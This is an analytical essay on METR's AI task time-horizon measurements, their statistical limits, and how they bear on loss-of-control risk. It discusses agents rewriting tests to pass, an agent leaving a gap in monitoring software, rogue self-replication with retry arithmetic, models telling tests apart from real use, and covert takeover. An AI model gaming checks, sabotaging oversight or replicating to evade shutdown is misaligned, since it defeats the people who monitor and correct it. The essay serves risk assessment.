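A time horizon measures how long a task takes a human, not how long the AI runs. The repair agent, for example, ran for 40 minutes on a 16-hour job. An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that an AI can do any job with an eight-hour day, and METR gives three reasons. First, the human times come from newcomers, so an eight-hour task in the suite may take an experienced employee far less time. Second, the suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Third, most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as changing surroundings or limited resources, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same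 length.

Even within software, the figure doesn't apply equally to every task of a given length. Of two jobs that each take a person three hours, one may require reading a lot of documentation, which a language model does almost instantly, and the other may depend on noticing that a picture looks wrong. Most HCAST tasks need no vision, and an agent can complete all of them by typing commands.

### From a set of horizons to a doubling time

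METR plots each model's horizon against its release date, using a vertical axis on which every doubling takes up the same distance. If horizons grow exponentially, the points fall on a straight line, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time *d*. After a time *T*, the horizon is then

*H*(*T*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*T*/*d*).

Kwa and colleagues calculated time horizons for 13 models released between 2019 and 2025. The oldest, GPT-2, had a horizon of two seconds, according to the blog review, and the newest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about 50 minutes. The horizon doubled roughly every seven months, although growth may have sped up in 2024. METR later gave the original doubling time more precisely as 196 days, with a confidence interval from 162 to 223 days.

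Kwa and colleagues checked in several ways whether the trend depended on the tasks they chose. Without the very short tasks, the growth rate for 2023 to 2025 stayed within 11% of the long-run rate. Models succeeded less often on the messier half of the tasks, but the trend was similar. A separate set of software problems, SWE-bench Verified, produced a shorter doubling time, perhaps because the people who estimated the problems' difficulty underestimated how long the easier ones take. METR's later work in other fields also found exponential growth, from very different starting levels.

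These checks make it more plausible that the growth rate reflects something general about the models, but they give much less support to the absolute values. If METR has overestimated every horizon by a factor of ten, models would reach any given length 3.3 doublings later, or just under two years at the original rate. METR also fitted exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves to the 2025 data, and the exponential fitted much better. It has not fitted a curve that levels off, because the data showed no slowdown, and without a slowdown the predicted ceiling could be almost anywhere. Even with a good fit to past data, forecasts that extend the exponential curve need further assumptions.

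### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR released a revised version of the measurement, Time Horizon 1.1. It changed 53 tasks, added 73 and removed 15, which brought the total to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved to different testing software and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models.

| Model | Original suite (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) |
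|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

The models had not changed. GPT-5's horizon rose by more than an hour mostly because the tasks were different, with some random variation between runs. Horizons from different versions of the suite should therefore never be compared directly. Opus 4.5's horizon on the new suite is more than double GPT-5's old value, but only about 50% longer than GPT-5's new one.

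Switching the testing software made a smaller difference, though not a trivial one for some models. With the tasks held fixed, the switch raised the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 to 164 minutes and lowered the estimate for o3 from 94 to 78 minutes. Both changes were well within METR's confidence intervals. The values in the table are from January, before METR corrected a further mistake in its curve fitting on 3 March 2026.

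Time horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time calculated from 2023 onward was 165 days on the original suite and 131 on the new one. Calculated from 2024 onward, it was 109 days on the original suite and 89 on the new one. The doubling time from 2019 onward stayed at 196 days, but METR hadn't retested any model from before 2023, so it used their old values.

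These doubling times imply very different yearly growth. A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, while 131 days multiplies it by about seven and 89 days by about 17. Most of the disagreement about how fast horizons are growing comes from the choice of starting year and task suite. A trend fitted to a shorter period shows a real change in growth rate sooner, but it relies on fewer models, so one unusually high or low estimate at either end can change the slope a lot.

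METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and therefore measure a slightly different trend, but it still regards the new suite as an improvement. The suite remained weak at the top of the range because METR had human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. These tasks determine the horizons of the strongest models, so an error that grows with task length is most likely to arise there and would distort the trend.

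### The ceiling at 16 hours

A few weeks later, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. This was twice the estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, testers need tasks both shorter and longer than that, including many that the agent fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the results did little to rule out a curve that crosses 50% at a much longer task length.

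Suppose a suite has eight tasks of about 16 hours and nothing longer, only these eight tasks matter, and the curve falls as gently as it did for Opus 4.5. An agent that solves four of them has a horizon of 16 hours. Solving five raises the horizon to 38 hours, and solving three lowers it to under seven, so one lucky or unlucky task changes the result by a factor of more than two. METR's actual fit is more stable because it uses every task, but the wide interval for Opus 4.6 has the same cause.

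Cotra (2026) wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* after joining METR. In it, she says she doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because there are too few very long tasks and their human times involve guesswork. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that Opus 4.6 is clearly better than its predecessors, but that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

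On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. This is a limit of the test, not evidence of where AI progress might stop. The suite might be unable to distinguish a model with a true horizon of 20 hours from one with a true horizon of 60 hours, although differences in this range would matter most to someone worried about loss of control.

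Measuring longer horizons requires longer tasks, which take a lot of skilled work to time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) observes that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. Timing five professionals on a 40-hour task would take 200 hours, and some of them would fail. Having an expert estimate the length takes much less work, but it replaces part of the human measurement that gave the horizon its meaning with a guess.

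### When an agent cheats

The explanation so far assumes that every success is genuine, but agents sometimes get a high score without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. The repair agent, for example, could change the tests so that they always pass. METR looks for suspicious runs with keyword searches, language models and manual checks. Several reviewers then examine the flagged runs and decide whether to change the score. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR also rewrote or removed some tasks because they were too easy to cheat on.

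When reviewers find a cheat, they have to decide how to count it, and near the ceiling this choice can affect the result more than anything else. Suppose that in ten runs on 16-hour tasks, an agent succeeds honestly five times, cheats three times and fails twice. Assume again that the curve falls as gently as it did for Opus 4.5.

| How the testers treat the three cheating runs | Success rate | Implied 50% horizon |
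|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 50% | 16 hours |
| Leave them out | 71% | About 77 hours |
| Count them as successes | 80% | About 171 hours |

Counting runs where the agent cheated as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Counting them as failures is safer for estimating what the agent will deliver, but may understate what it can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks if cheating had been impossible. Leaving the runs out is fair only if the agent cheats equally often on tasks it could do and tasks it couldn't. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, leaving them out would inflate its score, because most of the discarded runs would otherwise have been failures.

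If an agent cheats often, a single time horizon for it is hard to interpret unless the scoring rule is reported too. The problem gets worse as agents improve, because finding an unintended route to a high score takes some of the same skill as doing the task. A reviewer can read the whole record of a run on a short task, but in a run with thousands of actions may miss the one that changed the test.

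### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published a new set of measurements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from tests of public models on abilities relevant to AI research, which its full title also describes as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, the update includes tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original suite. It also includes more open-ended tasks, some of which require judgment, and models did worse on those than on coding.

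The headline figures come from press reports. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the claim that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The same report gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

A work week is well beyond 16 hours, so this result depends on the new long tasks and on how well METR has estimated their length. It also isn't directly comparable with the January series, because the tasks changed, and the models and period behind the trend may have changed too. The 110 days lie between the 131 and 89 days that METR calculated for different periods in Time Horizon 1.1, but this doesn't show that progress has slowed since the 89-day estimate or sped up since the 131-day one. Newsroom America gives the original plot a doubling time of four months, but the original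 paper's figure was seven months. Four months is close to the later estimate for models released since 2023.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports success rates by human working time, using tasks from OpenAI's own research. Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight hours. If we represent each range by its geometric midpoint, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours for October.

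That is a small fraction of a work week, though both horizons use the same unit. The two figures describe different work. OpenAI's tasks come from the middle of real projects, and success depended heavily on the type of job. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI also used its own methods to estimate human times and success rates, so the ratio between the two horizons isn't a precise measure of how much METR's tasks overstate the models' abilities.

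Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes the gap as evidence that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He also says that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extending METR's trend would predict. But four months is a short period to estimate a growth rate from, and a company's mix of tasks can shift as its staff hand over harder jobs. The rates in OpenAI's report also rose quickly between March and October, so its data support a much shorter horizon more clearly than a lasting difference in growth rate.

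## The risk argument rebuilt on measured horizons, and what that gained

METR tracks time horizons to get early warning of loss of control. In a November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) set a goal of regularly assessing whether the AI industry as a whole poses a significant near-term loss-of-control risk. METR therefore looks for abilities that should appear well before an AI could win a contest with humanity, above all the ability to do AI research.

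METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 considered three routes to disaster. In AI research automation, AI systems develop better AI systems. In rogue replication, an AI acquires computing power and runs copies of itself that people struggle to shut down. In sabotage, an AI secretly undermines its developer's research or safety tests. The length of the tasks an AI can complete matters for all three, but most for AI research automation.

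### From long tasks to loss of control

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* gives the core of the research route. If recent trends hold, in under a decade agents may match human researchers on difficult projects that take months. In some economic models, automating AI research would then compress many years of progress into months. The argument needs a few more steps to get from there to loss of control.

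1. The time horizons of AI agents on test tasks have grown exponentially and will keep growing for some years.
2. Agents that complete long test tasks can also complete long tasks in real AI research, perhaps after a delay.
3. Agents that can complete months-long research projects can do most of the work of AI research.
4. Automating that work makes AI progress much faster.
5. Faster progress soon produces an AI that can make and carry out long-range plans that humans cannot stop. *(Planning)*
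6. That AI has goals that conflict with human control, and its developers don't find or correct them in time.
7. Therefore people may lose control of AI, perhaps soon after the first clear warning.

Only the first half of (1) is a measurement. The second half is an extrapolation, and (2) depends on how well the test tasks represent real ones.

The claim that agents could do most of AI research (3) is compatible with people still doing some of it, such as deciding which projects are worth doing. This can severely limit the speed-up. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can't go more than ten times as fast, however quickly the agents do the rest.

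The claim about faster progress (4) also depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose research effort grows in proportion to AI capability, and the first doubling of capability takes a year. If each doubling needs twice as much effort as the last, every doubling takes a year. If each needs only 1.5 times as much, the doublings take 12 months, nine months, just under seven and so on, and in this idealised model capability grows without limit within four years. But if each needs three times as much, the second doubling takes 18 months, the third takes 27, and progress slows despite the automation.

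Bostrom's growth model was more favourable to an explosion than any of these cases, because he assumed improvement gets easier as intelligence rises. Economists now treat the question as open. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough to make acceleration self-sustaining.

### Replication without permission

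The agents of 2023 were far from able to replicate on their own, and two years later METR could still use short horizons as evidence of safety. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR repeated its conclusion about GPT-5 that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through research automation or rogue replication. It judged the new model a low-risk improvement and estimated its 50% horizon at two hours and 42 minutes, with an upper bound of just under six hours.

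A model that usually fails at day-long software jobs probably can't run a secret computing business. As with the 2023 tests, success is weaker evidence than failure, because a model that can complete week-long jobs might still fail when hosting companies close its accounts and investigators look for it.

A 50% success rate may also be the wrong standard for this route. Suppose replication has five stages, each of which would take a person a week, and an agent has a 50% chance of completing each one, independent of the others. If any failure ends the attempt, the agent completes all five about 3% of the time. If it can try each stage up to four times, its chance rises to about 72%. Opposition matters mainly because it limits retries. Even one success in 30 attempts might be enough, since a successful copy can make more copies.

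### Sabotage inside a developer

Sabotage needs the least work. If a developer asks our repair agent to fix the software that monitors other agents, the repair agent could leave a gap that lets those agents switch the monitoring off, and the harmful change might be one line long. A long horizon matters here mostly because developers give capable agents bigger jobs and more access, and because a reviewer is more likely to miss one bad line in the record of a week-long task than in the record of an hour-long one.

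Anthropic argued in 2025 that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible", and METR examined that claim in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR extended the inquiry to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which let it test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence. METR organised its findings under means, motive and opportunity. Task length is evidence about means, but it is almost no evidence about whether an agent would want to cause harm or whether the company's controls would let it.

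Evidence about models' motives is becoming harder to collect. In November 2026, METR researchers used AI agents to examine 19 tests of models' intentions and 36 tests of their abilities. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like bait. Bostrom's treacherous turn depends partly on this ability, since an AI can't behave well only for tests unless it recognises them. But a model can recognise a test without having a plan or anything to hide.

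### The planning premise moves to a later system

The research route closely resembles Bostrom's recursive self-improvement phase, in which skill at improving AI lets a system acquire every other superpower. Time horizons on research-related tasks measure progress towards that skill. The system doing the research doesn't need a long-term goal or have to outwit anyone, because its developer wants the work done and provides the computers.

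So the new argument mostly keeps the planning premise but applies it to a later system. Premise (5) is still that some successor will be able to make plans that people can't stop, and nobody can test a successor that doesn't exist. Expecting it to plan well means assuming that strategic ability improves along with everything else. Barak and Edelman would expect faster research to produce better engineers and programmers long before it produced a master strategist. But faster research could also lead to ways of training strategy that nobody knows today.

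The research route makes the planning premise easier to satisfy in one respect. If AI systems change every few weeks, the people overseeing them have less time to test each one and respond to problems. An AI doesn't have to plan as far ahead to beat opponents who are always a generation behind. Passive loss of control also becomes more likely, because developers may approve research they no longer understand to keep up.

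The replication and sabotage routes need only a much weaker form of the planning premise, applied to the system that exists now. A replicating AI has to outlast hosting companies and law enforcement, and a sabotaging AI has to get past its developer's monitoring, which may be good or bad. Neither has to out-plan civilization at the start, but turning a foothold into permanent control would still involve most of Bostrom's original problem.

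### AI 2027

The best-known forecast built on time horizons is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. They used two methods to estimate when AI could do all the coding at a leading AI company. One extended METR's trend to the task length they thought this would require. The other estimated when AI would do well on a test of research engineering, then added time for each gap between doing well on the test and doing the real job.

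The forecasters estimated how long people alone would take to reach each further milestone, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up the research. A step that would take people four years would take six months if AI made research eight times faster. In the published scenario, AI takes over coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Even when the scenario was published, some of the forecasters thought later dates were more likely.

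The first method needs a target horizon, and nobody knows how long that should be. Suppose fully automating coding requires a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. With a four-month doubling time, an AI that can do one-hour tasks would reach that in about two and a half years. If the required horizon is ten working years instead, reaching it would take more than two years longer.

The choice of target matters less if doublings speed up, a possibility to which the forecasters gave substantial weight. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is then

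40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

Ten doublings take 26 months instead of 40, and infinitely many take 40. An infinite horizon would describe an AI that is at least as good as people at software tasks of every length. But a curve with this shape looks almost like an ordinary exponential for its first few doublings, so early data provide little evidence for it.

In December 2025, the forecasters' new model put full automation of coding several years later than their earlier forecast. In April 2026 they moved their dates earlier, this time assuming that horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. Kwa, the METR researcher, had by then built a simpler, eight-parameter version of the December model. According to METR, this version predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

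### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Premise (4) is the step that most needs evidence from inside an AI company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing use and internal surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews.

METR concluded that, as of October, Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or to 3, according to the report as quoted in the newsletter thezvi. Most of the METR staff on the project shared the central estimate, but they disagreed with one another about how to interpret the evidence, according to the German version of the report in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet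 immer schneller voran*.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Naam explains that about five points on Epoch's own index have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If Anthropic's version behaves similarly, the faster rise means horizons double in slightly more than half the time they took before.

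The acceleration was visible partly because of three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Infobae reports that Anthropic had earlier given a figure of 1.7 in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. An outsider who saw only released models could have missed much of the acceleration.

METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. If the contributions simply add, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI use alone would have made progress around 1.7 times as fast. Most of this came from AI assisting people rather than agents doing research on their own, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next year, but it had little confidence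 in that finding, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the project.

Anthropic staff reported much larger gains in informal polls. Those using the most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

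Outsiders cannot check most of this. The full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies a roadmap for going faster.

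That is a reasonable concern, since a roadmap could cause the acceleration METR worries about. But Anthropic also had a commercial interest in how the report looked, because it was about to go public. METR did publish conclusions that were awkward for the company. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

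### What else could explain the speed-up

The twofold figure compares Anthropic with its own past, so an unusually slow past would inflate it. METR acknowledges this possibility for 2023 to 2025, and Naam argues that much of Anthropic's apparent acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. This objection weakens claims about the whole industry much more than it weakens the claim that AI helps Anthropic's researchers.

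The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Both findings could be true, because companies also spend more on staff, data, experiments and AI use. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents reached $2,400 in October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. One analysis could count this as extra spending and another as help from AI, so their explanations may partly overlap.

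In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that, under standard economic models, this increase implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output.

Eight times as much code need not produce eight times as much research. Suppose research output is proportional to *C*ᵃ × *R*¹⁻ᵃ, where *C* is code, *R* is everything else and *a* is the importance of code. If *R* stays fixed and *C* grows eightfold, output grows by a factor of 8ᵃ, which is 2 if *a* is one third and about 2.8 if *a* is one half. Kwa's conclusion also assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with him.

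A direct test showed a much smaller contribution from AI. METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already cut from about 45 minutes to under two. People had needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1% gain. Each model could spend up to $10,000 per run, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress.

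The models started from a program that people had already optimised heavily, so even small gains were hard to get. They also worked alone, and most of the speed-up at Anthropic comes from people and AI working together. So the result is compatible with a twofold speed-up, but it suggests that agents were still poor substitutes for the people who find improvements nobody knew of before.

### Checking forecasts against the record

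Nobody could check the claim of superhuman strategizing ahead of time. By contrast, it would count against the newer argument if task horizons stopped growing, or if research didn't speed up as they grew. METR's common scale also lets researchers compare GPT-4 with models released years later, though only within one version of the task suite.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes in February 2025. Extrapolating 18 months, roughly to the release of GPT-6 Astra, gives about six hours at the original doubling time of 196 days, and about 19 hours at a four-month doubling time, which is close to what the 2024 data suggested. The reported figure of about a 40-hour work week is well above both. The new tasks make the comparison rough, but the task lengths would have to be very wrong to bring 40 hours down to six.

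People who knew the measurements well also made forecasts that were too low. In an informal poll in late 2025, around a dozen METR staff gave an average probability of 68% that the 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours. Early in 2026, Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than about 40.

If we accept 40 hours as the 50% horizon, we can grade the poll with the Brier score. The forecast for 16 hours scores (1 − 0.68)², or 0.10, and the one for 32 hours scores (1 − 0.29)², or 0.50. Someone who said 50% to both would have scored 0.25 each time. Two related questions about a single year can't show that METR's staff are poor forecasters, but they do show that we can measure the error in a forecast about the horizon.

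*AI 2027* was wrong in the other direction. Naam points out that its fast scenario, put on a METR-style scale, had agents by late 2026 completing tasks that take people months. Even the most favourable current figure is about a week. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's study revealed little about when AI would replace most workers, but was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The second claim has held up so far on task length.

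But thezvi considers METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up in research to be several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. So *AI 2027* seems to have overestimated the length of tasks AI could finish alone and underestimated how soon AI would speed up research.

These two errors are consistent with each other if AI can accelerate research mainly by helping people, before it can complete long projects without them. In that case, some acceleration wouldn't require premise (3), and anyone waiting for month-long horizons would notice the change late. METR (2026) had raised a similar objection in May, when it reviewed the AI research section of Anthropic's February risk report: Anthropic's argument for low risk overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could automate research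 fully. METR also thought the survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small.

### When horizons reach a month

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and expected AI to reach a one-month (167-hour) horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, reaching 167 hours takes log₂(167/40), or 2.06 doublings, which is about seven months at the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports.

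| Starting point | Doubling time | When the horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 40 hours | 3.6 months | Mid-2027 |
| METR's tasks, 40 hours | 196 days | Around the end of 2027 |
| OpenAI's research tasks, about 2 hours | 3.6 months | Late 2028 |
| OpenAI's research tasks, about 2 hours | 196 days | Early 2030 |

On METR's tasks, AI reaches a month-long horizon well before the range forecast in 2025, even if growth returns to its old rate, because horizons have already grown faster than expected. If we start instead from the success rates that OpenAI reported for its own research, the old rate and the recent faster one both give dates within that range. The choice of tasks therefore affects the forecast of when AI could automate research more than the choice between these two growth rates does.

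In March 2026, METR researchers spent two hours simulating having access to AIs with a horizon of about 200 hours. This kind of exercise can help researchers notice which parts of their job would still need a person, though they have to guess how the AI would behave.

### Task lengths in safety policies

At least one developer used task length in its safety rules before METR published its trend. In 2024, Anthropic added a checkpoint to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. The checkpoint applied to models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Reaching it was a reason to test more thoroughly for dangerous abilities, not a finding that the model was dangerous. A year later, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, which shows how quickly models can get close to a threshold set at a fixed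 number of hours.

Anthropic's policy also contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Naam describes it as the point where AI doubles the pace of progress, which Anthropic says it will soon reach. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, based on METR's report and the policy itself. The answer depends partly on how much of the twofold speed-up comes from AI, and most of the evidence that would help outsiders decide is in the part of METR's report that Anthropic redacted.

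## What task horizons leave out of strategic planning

A safety policy that sets a threshold in hours of human work assumes that longer tasks require more of the abilities that would make an AI dangerous. That is fairly safe to assume for AI research but much less so for strategy. Bostrom's strategizing superpower covered planning, forecasting and setting priorities while other people try to stop the AI, and METR's tasks require some of these skills far more than others. Kwa and colleagues listed most of the gaps when they introduced the task-horizon metric in 2025, so the dispute is mainly about how much the gaps matter.

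### Opponents, scarce resources and irreversible mistakes

Kwa and colleagues name five systematic differences between their tasks and real-world tasks. The last column of this table applies them to the covert takeover Bostrom described.

| | METR's tasks | A covert takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A program checks the result | The AI has to judge its own progress |
| Other agents | None | Developers, governments and perhaps rival AIs |
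| Resources | Seldom tight | Limited money, computing power and time before discovery |
| Mistakes | Seldom costly | One can expose the whole plan |
| Surroundings | Mostly change only when the agent acts | Change all the time, partly in response to the AI |

The largest gap is the lack of opponents. Kwa and colleagues think that competing or coordinating with others probably makes a task harder, and METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) gives some evidence of how much this matters. It reports that agents at AI companies completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to verify. They did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of what an adversary would do. A long horizon evidently doesn't guarantee these skills. METR based this on agents from early 2026, though, and newer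 ones may do better.

METR left out tasks that punish single mistakes partly to save money. If one slip ruins an attempt, METR may pay a professional for hours of work without getting a usable completion time. But forgiving tasks overstate the ability of an agent that makes many mistakes and repairs most of them. An agent that takes 200 actions, gets 5% of them wrong, and notices and repairs 95% of its mistakes would finish with every mistake repaired about 61% of the time.

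If ten of those actions are irreversible, such as sending an email that could alert an investigator, the agent's chance of success drops to about 37%, even though its skill and the length of the job haven't changed. If none of the 200 actions could be reversed, its chance would be about one in 29,000.

Strategic planning can also require deciding how to use scarce resources. The repair agent can run the tests any number of times, but an AI that secretly rents computers might have to choose between running a second copy of itself and keeping a reserve in case the hosting company closes its account. Few of METR's tasks require this kind of choice.

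A changing environment may be less of a problem for an AI than for a person, because the AI works faster. If an agent does a job in 40 minutes that would take a person 16 hours, the environment has only 40 minutes to change. But speed doesn't help much if the plan has to wait for a delivery, a court ruling or an election.

### Sixteen kinds of mess

To see how much such differences affect the results, Kwa and colleagues gave every task that takes people a minute or longer a "messiness" score, which counts how many of 16 factors apply to it. The factors include limited resources, changing surroundings, a novel situation, a need for real-time coordination, and whether the task comes from real work.

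Each additional messiness factor lowered the agents' success rate by about eight percentage points below what task length predicted, so three more would turn a 50% chance of success into about 26%. Messiness explained roughly a quarter of the variation that task length did not. That is a substantial effect for a crude score, which counts a novel situation and a limited resource equally.

METR had few messy tasks to study. The average task scored 3.2 for messiness, and none scored above eight. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between nine and 15, and a takeover would presumably score near the top of the scale. If we extend the penalty of about eight percentage points per point of messiness from the average task to one that scores 15, the predicted success rate falls by 96 percentage points. For nearly any task, that gives a success rate below zero,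 so the relationship can't stay the same that far up the scale.

The main defence of the metric is that agents improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves of the suite. If this holds generally, messiness delays when AI can do a task but doesn't stop AI from eventually doing it. However, both halves are clean compared with writing a research paper, and the result covers only the lower half of the messiness scale.

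Witkin draws a harsher conclusion from the same analysis. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and he argues that METR should have made this its main result because those tasks better represent real engineering. He has a point about emphasis, but a success rate also depends on how long the tasks happen to be, so it can't replace a horizon. The 30% figure is also out of date. Time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper appeared, according to a January 2026 METR note on the metric's limitations by one of the paper's main authors. A separate horizon for the messier half, updated with each model, would address Witkin's objection better than either number.

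### Choosing what to do

In METR's original tests, the agent's instructions state the goal, but a strategist has to choose the goal first. Lee makes the same point about ordinary jobs, where it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal can change along the way, and people can disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. He adds that even human workers are hard to judge under these conditions.

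Kinniment and colleagues addressed part of this gap in METR's November 2026 update by adding judgment tasks, where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR researchers scored the designs. Designing an evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring, which is closer to setting priorities than anything in the original suite. In another, models rated philosophical arguments.

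Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at rating the arguments. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The article doesn't reconcile the two findings about evaluation design, but both can be true if a design can meet a minimum standard without being one that METR would use.

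On that reading, the models improved noticeably in a year and still produced nothing the experts wanted. The failure may not be permanent, but it is hard to extrapolate from two verbal grades. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Doubling the length of a task has a clear meaning, but nobody knows how many steps separate "borderline above the bar" from the judgment of a good research director.

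Judgment may improve more slowly than coding. Developers improve models largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can check thousands of them quickly. Choosing a research direction is harder to train this way because the result may take months to arrive and may have several explanations. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures on which progress has sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so the acceleration may not extend to other work.

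Even a model that designed excellent evaluations would have shown only some of the judgment a takeover needs. Evaluation designers know who will review their work and roughly what the reviewers want, but a strategist may have to choose between goals without feedback while other people try to make the wrong choice look attractive.

### Context built up over months

Experienced people plan well partly because they know their surroundings, such as which supplier is unreliable and which manager will object. METR's tasks are self-contained, so they don't require this knowledge, and METR times people who are as new to each task as the agent is.

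Kwa and colleagues tested agents on a small set of jobs from METR's own software. The agents did worse than the maintainers' working times would predict, but about as well as outside contractors' times would. So the horizon seems to transfer to real software jobs as long as we compare the agent with someone new to the code.

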